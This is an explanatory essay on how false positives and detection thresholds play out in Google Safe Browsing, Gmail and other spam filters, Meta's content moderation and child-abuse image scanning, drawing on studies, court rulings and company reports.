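On 25 September 2025, Safe Browsing flagged the whole domain of statichost.eu, a company that hosts other people's websites. The company's founder, ericselin, writes in *Google Safe Browsing Incident* that the listing lasted about six hours and also affected some customers' own domains. Anyone who tried to open an affected site saw a warning that it was deceptive.

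The owner of a new online shop reported in *False Positive* (Bawou market, December 2025) that Chrome started calling the site dangerous immediately after the owner added a login page. A new site with a login form looks a lot like phishing to a classifier, because most phishing sites are also new and have login forms.

The remedy is designed for sites that have a real problem. NameSilo's *How to Fix the "Deceptive Site Ahead" Google Flag* (2026) tells owners to remove all malicious code, open the security report in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, and then request a review. An owner whose site was clean all along has no malicious code to remove. In *False positive 'Deceptive Website' warning for personal domain*, one developer found that Search Console reported malware links but didn't show which pages they were on.

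Switching browsers rarely avoids a mistaken warning, because one Google listing triggers warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Apple also keeps its own list. In *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning on two of my legitimate sites*, an owner reported that Safari blocked both sites even though Google considered them clean, and that there seemed to be no working way to appeal. In *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a developer moved a product to a new domain after Safari flagged it, and Safari flagged the new domain too.

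These are the owners' own accounts, and some people who complain of a false positive may not know that their site has been hacked. But the accounts fit a warning from Matomo, which makes website analytics software, that false listings are more likely for new sites and those on cheap shared hosting. In 2009, by contrast, Google had a person check popular pages before listing them. So the owners most likely to be listed by mistake are often those with the fewest customers and the least help.

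The harm to wrongly listed sites is probably the best reason for a popular blocklist to be more cautious than an obscure one. Having more users multiplies the harm both from missing phishing sites and from blocking legitimate ones, but the harm to a legitimate site's owner can grow faster than the number of visitors turned away. A shop would hardly notice if a small extension turned away one visitor in a thousand, but it could be ruined if the major browsers turned away nearly everyone for even a few days.

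### How many people click through?

The effect of listing a site depends on whether people obey the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites.

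That last figure seems to support the fear that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, which was one reason Whittaker and colleagues insisted on precision. But the certificate warnings also looked different, and Firefox users clicked through only about a third of theirs. Later evidence is less clear. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 people about a warning they had just seen. People's reasons for obeying or ignoring it varied with the situation, and the researchers found no single main problem, such as people being used to warnings.

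If most people obey phishing warnings even when they can click through them, a correct listing protects most of a page's visitors, but a wrong one drives most of them away. The click-through option therefore reduces the harm from false positives less than it might seem, because it helps visitors who already know the site, while a new online shop depends on people who don't.

### Does reach explain the misses?

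Caution does not seem to be the main reason that Google's blocklist misses phishing pages. If it were, Google would often examine a page and decide that the evidence was too weak to list it. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested something close to this in May 2020, when they created 490 harmless copies of phishing sites and reported 315 of them to Google. Within a week, Google had listed 310 of the reported sites for desktop users, but only one of the 175 unreported ones.

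The two groups contained the same kind of page, so a high standard of evidence can't explain the difference. The problem was finding the sites. Once someone reported a site, Google almost always blocklisted it, typically within an hour and a half on desktop.

By April 2023, Google had become better at finding them. Pourmohamad and colleagues created another 245 sites and reported none:

| Type of unreported site | Sites tested | Listed within seven days |
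|---|---|---|
| Login page, no disguise | 105 | 57 |
| Login page, with cloaking | 70 | 4 |
| No login form at first | 70 | 0 |

Cloaking, which shows a harmless page to security companies' crawlers and the phishing page to everyone else, worked very well here. So did hiding the login form behind another step, such as scanning a QR code. Blocklisting was also slow. Google blocklisted none of the sites in the first half hour and only about 10% of the undisguised login pages in the first hour.

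This experiment also compared Chrome's default with its opt-in mode. Among undisguised login pages with random addresses, Google listed 18 of 35 when the visiting browser used standard protection and 23 of 35 when it used Enhanced Protection, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. With cloaking, it listed one of 35 under standard protection and three of 35 under Enhanced Protection.

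Blocklists' coverage of real phishing sites also rises after the sites are reported. *PhishLang* (2024) tested 1,595 ordinary phishing sites and reported those that the blocklists had missed. Safe Browsing's coverage rose from 51% to 84%, and SmartScreen's from 34% to 74%. For pages that disguised their text, Safe Browsing's coverage rose from 28% to 73%. The blocklists would have found some of these sites without the reports, but the test had no comparison group of unreported sites to show how many.

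If reach made default blocklists much more cautious, tools that people choose for themselves should catch far more. Kaur and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 with 4,042 new scam sites. They used Safe Browsing with Enhanced Protection on, SmartScreen, and two popular opt-in extensions:

| Tool | All scams, at first | All scams, after seven days | Login-stealing sites, at first | Other scams, at first |
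|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing (Enhanced) | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |

At first, Norton was only slightly ahead and Malwarebytes was no better than Safe Browsing. The type of scam mattered much more than the choice of tool. All four tools did badly on fake shops, job offers and investments, which persuade people to send money rather than reveal their passwords.

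The researchers reported every site to all four companies, and within the following week the opt-in tools, Norton and Malwarebytes, had overtaken the default tools in the number of sites listed. The opt-in tools may require less evidence because a mistake does them less harm, or they may handle reports better. The results fit both explanations, since the researchers didn't measure any of the four tools' false-positive rates. Even Norton missed more than half the sites after a week, which suggests that the default tools' caution is not the main problem.

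Google's older figures also support this. In cross-validation tests on the 2009 data, the classifier caught about 95% of the phishing pages at a threshold of 0.5, and more than 99.9% of non-phishing pages scored below 0.1. Lowering the threshold could have caught at most another 5% of the phishing pages Google had already collected, and none that it had never seen.

The evidence of caution is better for dangerous pages on sites that many people use. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) followed PDFs that lure people to harmful sites, checking their addresses against Google's Safe Browsing every day for 17 months. Google had listed only 0.4% of the addresses, and almost none of those were on well-known, reputable sites. Google's 2009 system also avoided blocking an entire popular site because of a few bad pages. But Google could have listed individual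 PDFs without blocking whole sites, and it may not have treated a document containing a bad link as phishing.

Reach also limits which detection methods a default can use. Chrome's on-device classifiers have to run on billions of ordinary phones and computers without slowing them down. Chrome stops if it can't extract a page's features within half a second, and Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can cause this by filling a page with unnecessary elements. The latest version of the content classifier they tested caught about 14% of new phishing sites.

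ReDence did far better on new sites, with very few false positives, but it took a median of 44 seconds to investigate each one. At that speed, checking ten billion items a day would mean running about five million investigations at once. Google could avoid most of that work by skipping repeat visits and familiar sites, but it would still need a quick way to choose which pages to investigate. Enhanced Protection gives Google more information for making that choice, but it reduces privacy, and Google lets each user decide whether to accept that.

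## How sure must a spam filter be before it acts?

How sure a spam filter must be depends mainly on what it does with the messages it flags. Deleting a message requires near certainty, while moving it to a spam folder requires less, as long as people check that folder.

Even if a filter as widely used as Gmail's has a low average error rate, its mistakes can fall mostly on one group of senders.

### A threshold for each action

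In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues matched the filter's threshold to the action it would take. They used λ for the number of missed spam messages that would be as bad as one lost legitimate message. The general threshold formula then becomes λ / (1 + λ).

| What the filter does with a flagged message | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
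| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| Returns it and asks the sender to re-send it to a private, unfiltered address | 9 | 0.9 |
| Does the same, but the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work | 1 | 0.5 |

The request to re-send could include a simple riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to stop spam software from replying. A companion paper, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, adds a filter that labels suspected spam but leaves it in the mailbox. Labelling also justifies a lower λ than deletion does.

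The last two rows of the table describe the same action, and the weight drops from 9 to 1 only because the recipient no longer counts the extra work for the sender. That may be reasonable for one person's mailbox, but a provider that handles a large share of all email would impose that work on a great many people.

The researchers tested their filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. At a threshold of 0.9, the best version caught 78% of the spam and, judging by its reported precision, lost about two legitimate messages. If losing a legitimate message counts as much as letting nine spams through, the filter reduced the total harm to about a quarter of what it would have been with no filter.

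At a threshold of 0.999, a simpler version caught 74% of the spam and again lost about two legitimate messages. But those two now counted as much as 1,998 spams, so using the filter was more than four times as bad as letting all 481 spams through. Other versions lost no legitimate mail and caught about 63% of the spam, but only at one of the 14 settings tested. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter wasn't safe enough to delete mail.

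### Caution that the threshold doesn't show

Two years later, in *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) estimated that for most people losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. His filter had a threshold of 0.9, which fits that estimate, but most of its protection against losing legitimate messages came from an earlier step.

The filter learned from about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages. It gave each word a probability of indicating spam:

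s / (s + 2h)

Here s is the number of times the word appeared in spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and h is the same figure for legitimate mail. Graham chose the 2 by trial and error to reduce false positives. With it, a word equally common in both kinds of mail gets a spam probability of one third instead of one half.

The doubling has a much larger effect on a whole message than on a single word. The filter picks the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and in effect multiplies their odds. The doubling halves the odds for most words that have appeared in both kinds of mail, so ten such words cut the message's odds of being spam by a factor of about a thousand. Words that have appeared only in spam still get 0.99, so the filter still catches obvious spam. Graham found that few messages scored in the middle of the range and that moving the threshold would have made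 little difference.

Graham also pointed out that a legitimate message is harder to notice the more spam there is in the folder. As the filter improves, people have less reason to check the folder, so each false positive can do more harm even as false positives become rarer.

In a later essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham reported that his filter caught 99.5% of spam with a false-positive rate below 0.03%. An earlier filter by other researchers had caught 92%, with a false-positive rate of 1.16%. But Graham had trained his filter only on his own mail. The word "Lisp", a programming language, appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in the spam, so it worked almost like a password. Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, both because of words like this and because people disagree about what counts as spam.

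### Gmail's spam folder

Gmail combines a spam filter for everyone with adjustments for each user. In its *Advisory Opinion Request* (2022) to the US Federal Election Commission, Google said more than 1.5 billion people used Gmail each month.

Gmail can put a message in the promotions tab, which is on by default, as a milder action than sending it to spam. When The Markup (2020), a news site, tested how Gmail sorted political email, about 50% went to promotions, 40% to spam and 11% to the primary inbox. Someone who opens the promotions tab now and then will still see the messages sorted there.

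Users can correct either kind of mistake, but they are more likely to see missed spam because it arrives in the inbox. They have to open the spam folder to find a false positive. A filter that learns from users' corrections will therefore probably get too few reports of its false positives.

Since 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have also set requirements for anyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending close to 5,000 or more messages a day to such accounts, must follow extra rules. Rules like these can reduce both kinds of error because they give the filter better evidence about who sent a message.

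A sender whose mail ends up in spam can ask for help through Google's Sender Contact Form. If Google agrees, it temporarily turns off the signals that caused the problem. Once they are back on, the sender's mail has to stay out of the spam folder without help.

### Campaign emails in the 2020 election

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated American campaign emails. They created 34 accounts on each service and signed them up for emails from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. The 102 accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

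The main results came from 22 accounts per service that the researchers left untouched. Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones to spam. Yahoo's spam rate was also higher for Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

Whether these were all false positives depends on the definition of spam. Judge Michelle Friedland remarked at a later court hearing that spam is "kind of in the eye of the beholder", according to Courthouse News Service. The accounts had subscribed to every campaign, so the emails weren't unsolicited. But Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want, and beyond subscribing, these accounts had given no sign of wanting the emails.

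To find the cause, the researchers then paired Republican emails with similar Democratic ones, first by features such as length, links and capital letters, and then by topic. In Gmail, the gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison, so differences in wording or layout are unlikely to explain most of it.

However, a filter can also judge a sender by how many people have complained about its emails, and the researchers couldn't match senders on this because they had no data on complaints. Gmail did send a larger share of both parties' emails to spam in weeks when the parties sent more, which would fit an explanation based on complaints. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and say they have no reason to think the companies intended the bias.

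They also tested what users could do about it. On four Gmail accounts, they moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail sent only 5.3% of Republican emails and none of the Democratic ones to spam. Doing the same on Outlook had little effect. Just reading the emails changed almost nothing on any service.

*GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, by the main Republican fundraising platform, WinRed, cites this study but says that Gmail kept filtering Republican emails even after campaign staff had repeatedly moved them to the inbox. That may be true for those staff, but the experiment found the opposite.

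### Why uneven errors matter more in a dominant filter

Suppose two rival campaigns each have a million subscribers, and a filter sends 68% of one campaign's emails to spam but only 8% of the other's. If 1% of subscribers use that filter, the first campaign reaches about 6,000 fewer inboxes than its rival with each mailing. If 60% use it, the difference is 360,000, enough to affect how much money each side can raise.

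When people use many different filters, the filters' biases can also partly cancel out, as Gmail's and Outlook's did in 2020, but nothing offsets the bias of a filter that nearly everyone uses.

An average error rate would not show this problem. If one legitimate email in 1,000 came from a campaign, and half of those campaign emails were Republican, sending two-thirds of the Republican emails to spam would add only about 0.03 percentage points to Gmail's overall false-positive rate. Google could therefore report excellent accuracy even if its filter had a large effect on an election.

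Which service was more uneven also depends on the measure. Gmail had the bigger gap in percentage points, but Outlook let through 4.2% of Democratic emails and 24.6% of Republican ones, a ratio of about six to one, while Gmail's ratio was less than three to one. The Republican complaints nevertheless focused on Gmail. The journalist Mike Masnick, quoted in Krebs (2025), thinks this was because Gmail suited a story about Republicans as victims. Still, Gmail's size would be a good reason to examine it first.

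### Who can complain about a spam filter?

In April 2022, three Republican committees used the study in a complaint to the FEC, which enforces campaign finance law. The Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022) described the filtering as an unlawful gift to Democrats. According to Greenwood's *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026), the FEC dismissed the complaint.

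The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google that October. The RNC said that Gmail had sent its important end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row (Fortune, 2022). Google replied that "we simply don't filter emails based on political affiliation". The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, says that the researchers who did the study had criticized the RNC's reading of it.

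A district judge dismissed some of the claims in 2023 and the rest in 2024, according to MediaPost. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The appeals judges found that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and the RNC had not claimed to be a user. They also thought that making Google owe senders a duty of care could discourage useful spam filtering. They didn't decide whether the filter was biased.

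That last concern is reasonable, since lawsuits over false positives alone would push providers to let more spam through. But the ruling, which isn't binding precedent, also leaves a sender whose email is wrongly filtered with little legal recourse. The recipients are Gmail's users, but they may never learn that an email is missing.

### How an optional blocklist becomes a default

Mail server operators can also use shared blocklists of internet addresses or domains that others have linked to spam. Each operator decides which lists to trust and what to do when a sender is on one. Some lists are much more aggressive than others. UCEPROTECT, for example, has three levels. The first lists individual addresses, the second lists ranges of addresses around repeat offenders, and the third can list all of an internet provider's addresses, including those of customers who have never sent spam.

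An aggressive blocklist can suit a small company that gets little mail from strangers and can recover the occasional lost message. But as more operators adopt the same list, a wrong listing cuts the sender off from more people, even if the list's standards never change. Those people didn't choose the list and probably don't know it exists. Once most operators use it, it is effectively the default, and the same mistakes occur across services.

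SURBL, a Dutch blocklist of domains that appear in spam and scams, had some of that reach in 2025 because Gmail used its data. It listed WinRed, and Gmail users began to see WinRed links labeled "potentially suspicious or unsafe" in red banners. According to a New York Post story reposted by Horton (2025), people close to the dispute traced the warnings to SURBL.

SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told Krebs that the listing had nothing to do with politics. WinRed's emails kept arriving at spamtraps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Dijkxhoorn suspected that someone had bought the mailing lists or copied addresses from the internet. In the last week of July 2025, Koli-Lõks, another company that monitors spamtraps, recorded nearly four times as many hits from WinRed as from ActBlue, the Democratic platform. Some of that gap could be due to differences in how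 much email each side sent, but people don't sign up for newsletters with a spamtrap's address.

WinRed saw the listing as foreign interference in an election. On 28 August, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law (*Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, 2025). A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that Gmail relies on objective signals, such as how often people mark a sender's emails as spam, and applies them equally to everyone.

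By then SURBL had agreed to remove WinRed from its list, without explaining why it had listed WinRed. Google stopped using SURBL by mid-September. WinRed says Google later promised to stop using other foreign lists too, including those of Spamhaus, one of the best-known providers. According to Salesforge, a company that sells email software, a SURBL listing now affects only people whose mail operator checks SURBL's list.

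*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell that estimated how much the filtering cost Republicans by comparing first-time donations through WinRed with their normal levels. Between 30 June and 15 September 2025, these donations were down 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The researchers estimated that this drop and an earlier one on Outlook amounted to 142,126 lost donations worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which is a lot for a first online donation, so the total is less convincing than the drop.

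The estimate gives an idea of what is at stake when large providers distrust the same sender. Lost donations don't prove that the filters were wrong, because correctly filtering emails sent to a bought mailing list would also reduce donations. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that a few companies have too much unaccountable power over political communication even if their filtering is legitimate.

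### Different treatment for political senders

Google has twice tried treating campaign email separately. The FEC approved a first pilot despite thousands of opposing comments, Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides* reported. It ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) inferred from the rules that Gmail would rely less on its global filter and more on each user's own. That would have brought Gmail closer to Graham's personal filters, at least for political email. Google said the RNC never signed up for the pilot.

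Google began a new version of its Verified Political Sender Program on 8 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. According to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026), campaigns must use SPF and DKIM, two technical checks that help Gmail confirm which domain sent an email, and keep their spam complaints below 0.3% on average over 14 days.

It isn't clear how much Gmail's Verified Sender Program loosens the spam filter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) said the program would let campaigns bypass the filter more easily. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from the campaign software company NGP VAN, says the program doesn't bypass the filter.

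If it does loosen the filter, Gmail users will get more unwanted email but fewer false positives. The complaint limit offers only partial protection. A campaign that emails a million people can stay under the limit with 2,900 complaints, and many annoyed recipients will delete an email without reporting it. In the New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington complained that Google had created a "VIP lane" for campaigns.

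Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, thought the program might finally help settle whether Republican emails go to spam because of their politics or because of poor sending practices. To find out, researchers would need to compare campaigns from both parties with similar complaint rates, which Iqbal and colleagues couldn't do in 2020.

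## What do small error rates mean on a platform with billions of users?

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removes fewer than one in a thousand of the items people post on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of its removals is a mistake. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. The first is close to the false-positive rate, since nearly all posts are harmless, and the second is one minus precision.

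People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. Even if Meta wrongly removed only one in ten thousand, it would have made at least 20 million mistakes. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that Meta misses, which are harder to count.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that it would remove less content. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. If "millions" meant three million, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and says the figure excludes action against large spam attacks.

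Meta kept using software to search for illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and raised the thresholds for removal. It required more than one layer of review for some removals. For teenagers, Meta kept the stricter approach and continued to hide bullying before anyone reported it.

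This mostly follows the threshold formula. A missed insult does less harm than a missed terrorist recruitment video, so Meta should be surer before it removes the insult. Waiting for a report also raises the base rate, because reported posts are more likely to be harmful than posts picked at random. The drawback is that someone has to see the post first. In a private group whose members all enjoy abusing the same person, perhaps nobody will report it.

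### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

Meta said it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later reported that the reduction had grown to more than 75%.

A company can cut its mistakes this much simply by removing less, and Meta did remove less in many policy areas. The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen more slowly. It was 10% to 20% in December 2024, and just under 10% on Facebook and just under 13% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If, for example, 15% of American removals were wrong at first and 10% were wrong later, the number of removals would have to fall by more than 60% for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%. The real figures may differ, since the later percentages are global and Meta may not have measured the earlier ones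 in the same way.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of removed content against the company's rules, and that sometimes two people review the same item and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

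To track what it misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. One missed post with a million views therefore counts for more than a thousand missed posts that nobody opens. This is a sensible way to count harm, but it doesn't measure the false-negative rate, the share of harmful posts that Meta missed.

Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged after January 2025, with small increases in bullying and in violent content on Facebook. The figures for violent and graphic content have since risen a good deal further:

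| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

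The last figure is about three times the first. The change in labelling alone could account for much of that rise, so not all of it should be attributed to leniency. But Meta attributed part of the first increase to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, and the later fall came after it adjusted its detection software, both of which fit the usual trade-off.

Prevalence also depends on what the rules forbid. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the same month, and a post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss, however many people see it. Prevalence could therefore stay the same while users saw more of the kind of posts Meta used to remove.

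Better software can reduce misses without a matching rise in false positives. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to large language models that found posts its older systems had missed. Overall precision didn't get worse, but that figure combines every kind of violation, so precision for nudity could have declined.

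A single system can also fail everywhere at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time.

### What the critics said

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes. EFF (2025) mentioned reports that these mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions evenly, not just on the most heated topics in American politics.

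Others expected far more harmful posts to get through. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That looks too pessimistic if Meta's prevalence figures are even roughly right. Meta had also said it would still act on reports in those areas.

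In April 2025, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized the company in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for making the change hastily and publishing nothing about whether it had first studied the effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to check whether less automated detection would do more damage in some countries than in others, especially during armed conflicts. This is a serious gap in Meta's evidence, because the company's first claims of success covered mistakes in the United States, and about 95% of its users live elsewhere.

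The Board's decisions that day covered errors of both kinds by Meta. The company had left up three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of 2024. It had also taken down a drag artist's video over a word that its rules allow people to use about themselves.

### AI reviewers and the 2026 elections

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would rely less on contractors and more on AI built on large language models. Such models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

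*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Guardian interviews in which some staff said Meta's AI moderation often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts it should have left up. They also said users now found it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

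Both accounts could be true, since a system can be better on average but worse in Burmese. The better average doesn't help a Burmese-speaking user who has nobody to appeal to.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for two mistakes around elections. Shortly before the midterms, Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement. In Brazil, it had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of President Lula, who was running for re-election. The Board asked why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a programme in which a person reviews decisions about certain important accounts before they take effect.

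Cross-check makes sense for accounts like these, since an appeal that succeeds after the vote does little good. But it protects people who are already prominent, as Google's manual checks of popular websites did. A local campaigner with 300 followers has to rely on the automated system and the appeals process.

The Board also complained that Meta publishes figures on its activity but none that properly measure how well its election work succeeds. Meta's figures on scam advertisements have a similar problem. The company removed over 159 million in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, not of all scam advertisements, so it leaves out scams that nobody found.

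### Does moderation at this size mean choosing which errors to make?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that it does. In one of her examples, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. Its software blocked volunteers who were organizing to sew masks for medical workers, while scammers' advertisements for masks got through.

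American free speech law tends to treat each person's speech as a right that the general good can't easily override. Douek thinks this approach can't work for a platform that makes millions of decisions a day, because it will get some wrong under any rule. At best, it can get most decisions right and choose which kind of mistake to favor. It has to decide which error rates are reasonable and be open about them. During the pandemic, platforms accepted more mistakes than usual because they thought that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating.

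Douek combines this with proportionality, the principle that a more drastic action needs a stronger justification. A platform needs little procedure to label every post that mentions 5G, but it should give someone a real chance to object before or after it closes their account. It can also show a post to fewer people or make it harder to share. These milder measures make each false positive less harmful, but someone who isn't told that their post is reaching fewer people may never know there is anything to appeal.

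The argument fits the decision theory well, but it leaves open who chooses which errors to accept. A platform may prefer the errors that drive away the fewest advertisers or cause the least trouble with governments, which aren't necessarily the least harmful ones. Also, not every mistake helps to avoid another. Meta's bug added false positives, and nothing suggests that it protected anyone. A platform that says errors are inevitable should still have to show that it couldn't have reduced both kinds of error.

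*Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019) makes a stronger claim, that "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well." It gives three reasons. People whose posts a platform removes will usually disagree with the decision. Moderation depends on judgement and context, which general rules can't fully capture. And if Facebook made the right decision on 99.9% of the 350 million photos that people uploaded every day, it would still make 350,000 mistakes a day.

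The photo example is the weakest of the three because making more decisions doesn't raise each user's risk, though it does make mistakes harder to correct. Most review teams would be overwhelmed by 350,000 mistakes a day.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful items are rare. If 0.5% of photos broke the rules, a platform that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate. Meta's wrongful removals are below 0.1% of all content, so it meets the standard in Masnick's example for false positives. People are still angry about its moderation, as he predicted.

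Masnick's point about judgement is harder to answer. He once asked a conference of moderation specialists to decide eight cases, and they weren't unanimous on any of them. If specialists disagree that much, some of what a platform records as error is disagreement about the rules, which better software won't remove. Masnick is right that moderation is impossible to do well if that means satisfying nearly everyone. But his argument doesn't rule out moderation that does less harm than the available alternatives, and he says himself that companies can improve.

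### Scanning for child abuse images

Misses and false positives are hardest to balance for images of child sexual abuse, because a miss can leave a child with an abuser and a false positive can lead police to investigate an innocent parent. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Over two million of them concerned shared photos and videos.

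Companies use two methods to find abuse images. Matching software turns each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known system, can recognise resized copies. Matching should almost never flag an innocent family photo, but it can't find new abuse images. For those, a company needs a classifier, which labels a picture by what it appears to show.

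In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a classifier's mistake. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of email and photos. Human review hadn't prevented the mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures.

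Google could have undone most of the lasting harm without raising its threshold, by restoring the account once the police had cleared him.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. Hundreds of scientists objected in an open letter in May 2024. They assumed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, lower than they thought any existing detector could achieve. WhatsApp users send about 140 billion messages a day. If a detector with that error rate checked only one in a hundred of them, it would wrongly flag about 1.4 million a day.

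Child-protection groups reply that matching has worked for years with very few mistakes, and that people can check what a classifier flags before anyone reports it to the police. Their case for matching is strong. The Commission's impact assessment cited an estimate that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion checks. At 1.4 billion checks a day, that would be at most about one mistake every five weeks.

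For new images, the assessment cited a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, that could reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abuse images in a test set. This may still be consistent with what the scientists said. If half the test images showed abuse, the false-positive rate would be about 0.08%, close to the one the scientists assumed. At that rate, if one in a million of the 1.4 billion messages contained such an image, the classifier would find 1,120 of the 1,400 and wrongly flag about 1.1 million others, so its precision would be about 0.1%.

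Reviewers would then have to look at more than a million private messages a day, many of them presumably family photos or pictures teenagers had sent each other. That is a harm in itself, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. The case for classifiers is much stronger where other evidence already gives reason to suspect an account, because the base rate is higher there.

EU member governments moved away from compulsory scanning. In November 2025 they agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

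### Reasons, appeals and published error rates in the EU

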